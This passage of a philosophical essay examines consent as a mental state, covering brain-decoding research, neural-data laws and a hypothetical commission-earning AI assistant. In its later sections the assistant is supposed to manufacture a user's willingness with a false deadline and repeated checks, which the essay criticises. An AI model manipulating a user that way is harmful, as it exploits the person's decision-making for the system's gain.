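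A more promising approach looks at what someone does to find out. Munch argues in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy* that the right to privacy restricts inquiry, meaning the steps people take towards answering a question. A man who hides a camera in someone's house violates the right even if he never watches the footage, but a woman who buys an X-ray device to spy on a neighbour and never uses it does not. Munch offers only a necessary condition, so the account doesn't settle which inquiries are wrong, but it helps distinguish two things Nina's assistant might do. Noticing from her bookings that she likes legroom is part of the job she gave it. Searching her private correspondence for signs that she has made up her mind is a further inquiry, which she may not have allowed.

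People care about the method but disagree about which methods are intrusive. Wang and colleagues review earlier research in which people disliked having cameras in their homes, even after being assured that the cameras detected only whether someone was there and stored no images. Some said they would prefer a system that used their emails and texts.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) addresses the fear that AI will be able to infer "everything from everything", which would defeat any rule that protects only certain categories of data. A rule about inquiry is less exposed to this problem because it can forbid a method of finding something out, whatever kind of data the method starts from.

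### What brain recordings can reveal

The most direct way to find out what someone has decided would be to measure her brain. In 2007, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people in a scanner to make a very simple decision in secret, whether to add or subtract two numbers. The researchers correctly identified the choice from brain activity about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

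Later work has concentrated on language. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues trained a decoder on three people who had each listened to stories in a scanner for 16 hours. As they listened to new stories, it produced a rough paraphrase that matched the actual words better than chance at 72% to 82% of the points tested. It also picked up some of the gist of stories they told themselves silently. The participants could defeat it by thinking of something else, such as the names of animals. By 2025 Tang and Huth had reduced the training for a new person to about an hour.

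Implanted electrodes do much better. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that an implant let a man with motor neurone disease communicate, getting 97.5% of his words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. He was trying to speak, however, not keeping his thoughts to himself. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying. With a vocabulary of the same size, they got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. They also detected traces of numbers when participants counted shapes in their heads, even though the participants hadn't been told to count in words.

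None of these systems detects whether someone has waived an objection, and even perfect decoding of inner speech might not. Ruth may think the words "Paul can have the car" when she decides to lend it, but also when she is only considering it or imagining what her brother would say. The words are evidence that she has decided, as they would be if she said them aloud.

### Permission to look

If reading Ruth's mind without her consent would violate a right, Paul needs permission to look before he can learn whether he has permission to drive. On the mental-state view, she can silently give him permission to look too. But if he read her mind to check whether she had, he would need permission for that look as well, and so on without end.

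Ruth can stop this regress by deciding that Paul may find out anything he likes about her plans for the car, including whether she has made this decision. If she has, he violates no right by looking. But Paul has to decide whether to look before he knows what he will see. If he looks and discovers that she didn't mind, he is still culpable, like Hurd's reckless man.

Paul's grounds for looking must therefore come from something he can observe without intruding. A friend Ruth confided in might tell him, for example, so he doesn't need to hear it from Ruth herself. But it is hard to imagine good enough grounds for scanning someone's brain without asking her, and if Paul is willing to ask Ruth for a scan, he can ask her for the car instead, which makes the scan unnecessary.

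If Mainz is right, Paul needs no permission to draw conclusions from what he already knows, so the regress never starts in those cases.

Kunz and her colleagues built a real system for giving permission to look. To stop an implant from decoding thoughts that its user meant to keep private, they had it wait until the user silently thought a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. Thinking the password is a purely mental act that switches the decoder on. But the implant has to monitor the user's brain to detect the password, so the user must have permitted that monitoring in some other way. The participants did this when they agreed to join the trial. The password isn't a clear case of secret consent either, because the user thinks it so that the device will detect it, and Manson could reasonably count that as communicating.

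Defenders of the mental-state view can accept all of this. They can treat mental privacy as one more right that a person waives by deciding to waive it, and the regress as a problem about evidence. The regress gives Paul a strong reason to begin by asking, but it doesn't show that Ruth's consent consists in her answer.

### What the law protects

Lawmakers have begun to regulate brain data and the detection of emotions, though mostly in narrow ways.

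| Where | In force since | Rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | October 2021 | The constitution requires the law to protect brain activity and information from it | Leaves the details to legislation and the courts |
| Colorado | August 2024 | Companies need consent to process neural data | Covers only data for identifying people |
| California | January 2025 | Consumers can limit how businesses use their neural data | Consumers must opt out |
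| European Union | February 2025 | Bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education | Exempts medical and safety uses |
| Montana | October 2025 | Companies need consent to collect and use neural data | Extends a law on genetic privacy, not a general one |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Companies need consent to process neural data | Covers only the central nervous system |

Chile's Supreme Court applied the constitutional protection in August 2023. It ordered the American company Emotiv to delete its brain data on Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used one of its headsets, even though he had accepted the company's terms. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

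Colorado's privacy act defines consent as a clear, affirmative act, so a company there can't start recording on the assumption that a customer has silently agreed. The law avoids the regress by requiring outward agreement at the start.

These laws do much less to limit inference from ordinary data. California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. If a headset showed that Nina was willing to pay for legroom, the reading would be neural data, but the same conclusion drawn from her browsing history would not. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the definition would not cover an assistant that guessed Nina's intentions from her typed messages. More general rules still apply. As IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* explains, Article 22 of the GDPR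 gives people a say over fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but the purchase of a $40 seat would probably not qualify.

### Willingness that a system has produced

An assistant that earned a commission on upgrades could try to make Nina willing, as well as find out whether she was. Suppose it shows her a photograph of a cramped middle seat, warns her that the offer ends in two minutes, and waits until she thinks "fine, buy it". Her decision is real, and the assistant may have excellent evidence of it, but the assistant helped produce that evidence.

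In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks when the history of a preference weakens consent based on it. He imagines someone who gives away an ornament because her family punished her, as a child, for wanting anything for herself. Her generosity is now genuine, and she endorses it on reflection, but Pettigrew still thinks it somewhat wrong for a visitor who admires the ornament to accept it. In a contrasting case, Holt never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from a partner and from society. Caring for the child changes Holt's view of parenthood. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though unjust pressure led to the change.

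Pettigrew argues that the two processes differ in how much room they left for the person's own agency. Holt came to value parenthood by paying attention to it, whereas the owner of the ornament had to want the right things or face punishment. Pettigrew is writing about unjust societies and families, but the distinction is useful for software too. If the assistant arranged for Nina to try the extra legroom on a short flight, she could make up her own mind about it. A false deadline would give her less time to think and a bad reason to hurry.

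Defenders of the mental-state view can also accept this limit, since they have always required that the choice be free and informed. Alexander thinks it is difficult to determine what a person must know in order to consent, but not to determine what may motivate her. Nina's case suggests that the second question is difficult too. The photograph is accurate and nobody has threatened her, so defenders need to explain which pressures leave a decision her own.

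Constant measurement makes the problem worse. Suppose Nina is wavering, and at any moment there is a 5% chance that she favours buying the seat. If the assistant makes 60 independent checks, it has about a 95% chance of finding her in favour at least once. Errors accumulate in the same way. If she is never in favour, but each check has a 1% chance of showing that she is, 60 checks have a 45% chance of producing at least one false yes. A passing inclination surely isn't a decision, as a defender can say, but an assistant that profits from sales has no incentive to tell the two apart.

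One could also object to the attempt to change her mind, whatever she then decides. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), who argue for a legal right to mental integrity, show that medical lawyers start from the rule that touching a patient without her consent is unlawful, however kind the motive. Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025) observe in *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?* (The Philosophical Quarterly) that people discuss the need for valid consent much less often when a medical intervention is psychological. If psychological interventions require consent as bodily ones do, the assistant may need Nina's permission to try to change her preferences before it can rely on the result.

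Such a right would need a threshold, because friends, newspapers and advertisements change people's minds all the time. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* discusses a proposal by Douglas and Forsberg that only significant interference infringes the right. They compare trivial influences to waving a hand close enough to someone's arm to make the hairs quiver, which doesn't infringe that person's right to bodily integrity. *Enslaving Minds*, an article on freedom of thought, puts more weight on whether an influence undermines or bypasses a person's mental autonomy. By that test, a false two-minute deadline is more objectionable than an honest photograph, even if the photograph sells more seats.

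### Being asked when the answer is known

Suppose none of these problems arises. Dan has freely decided to lend Carla the book his mother gave him, and he has also allowed her to use a perfect detector to find out whether he has decided to lend it. If she checks the detector, takes the book from his shelf and leaves without a word, Dan might still wish she had asked.

Healey thinks they lack the shared understanding that asking would have given them. He thinks his account may not suit arm's-length business dealings, but it could still apply to a patient and a surgeon she has just met, because it depends on each being able to recognise and respond to the other's reasons. It is doubtful whether software can do that, so Healey's argument gives Nina less reason to want her assistant to ask than to want a friend to ask.

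Being asked also lets a person choose when her decision takes effect, whoever is asking. People often treat a decision they have told nobody about as provisional, as Harriet did with her scarf. When Paul asks for the car, Ruth can think again, or tell him to have it back by six. If he acts as soon as a detector shows she has decided, she loses that opportunity. Nina would lose it too, even if her assistant was right about what she had decided.

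The mental-state view can accommodate this in two ways. Ruth may have decided that Paul can have the car *if he asks*, like the colleague in Pallikkathayil's example who wanted people to ask for his book. Paul then violates her right if he takes the car without asking, however clearly he can read her mind. If detectors became common, many people would probably attach such a condition. Or Ruth may have a separate claim to be asked, which she keeps even after giving up her claim over the car. But defenders can't accept that asking is always necessary, because Ruth might have decided that Paul can have the car whether he asks or not.

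Reading someone's mind can also be a way of asking her for consent. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported on 54 patients with severe brain injuries who showed little or no sign of awareness. Five of them could change their brain activity on request by imagining playing tennis or walking around their homes. The researchers then asked one of these patients six yes-or-no questions about his life. He imagined tennis for one answer and walking for the other, and answered five of the questions correctly. A surgeon could use the same method to ask such a patient whether she agrees to an operation. If she chose to agree and imagined tennis to say so, she would have made the inner choice that Hurd requires and expressed it as Dougherty requires. Her doctors would still have to establish that she had understood the question.
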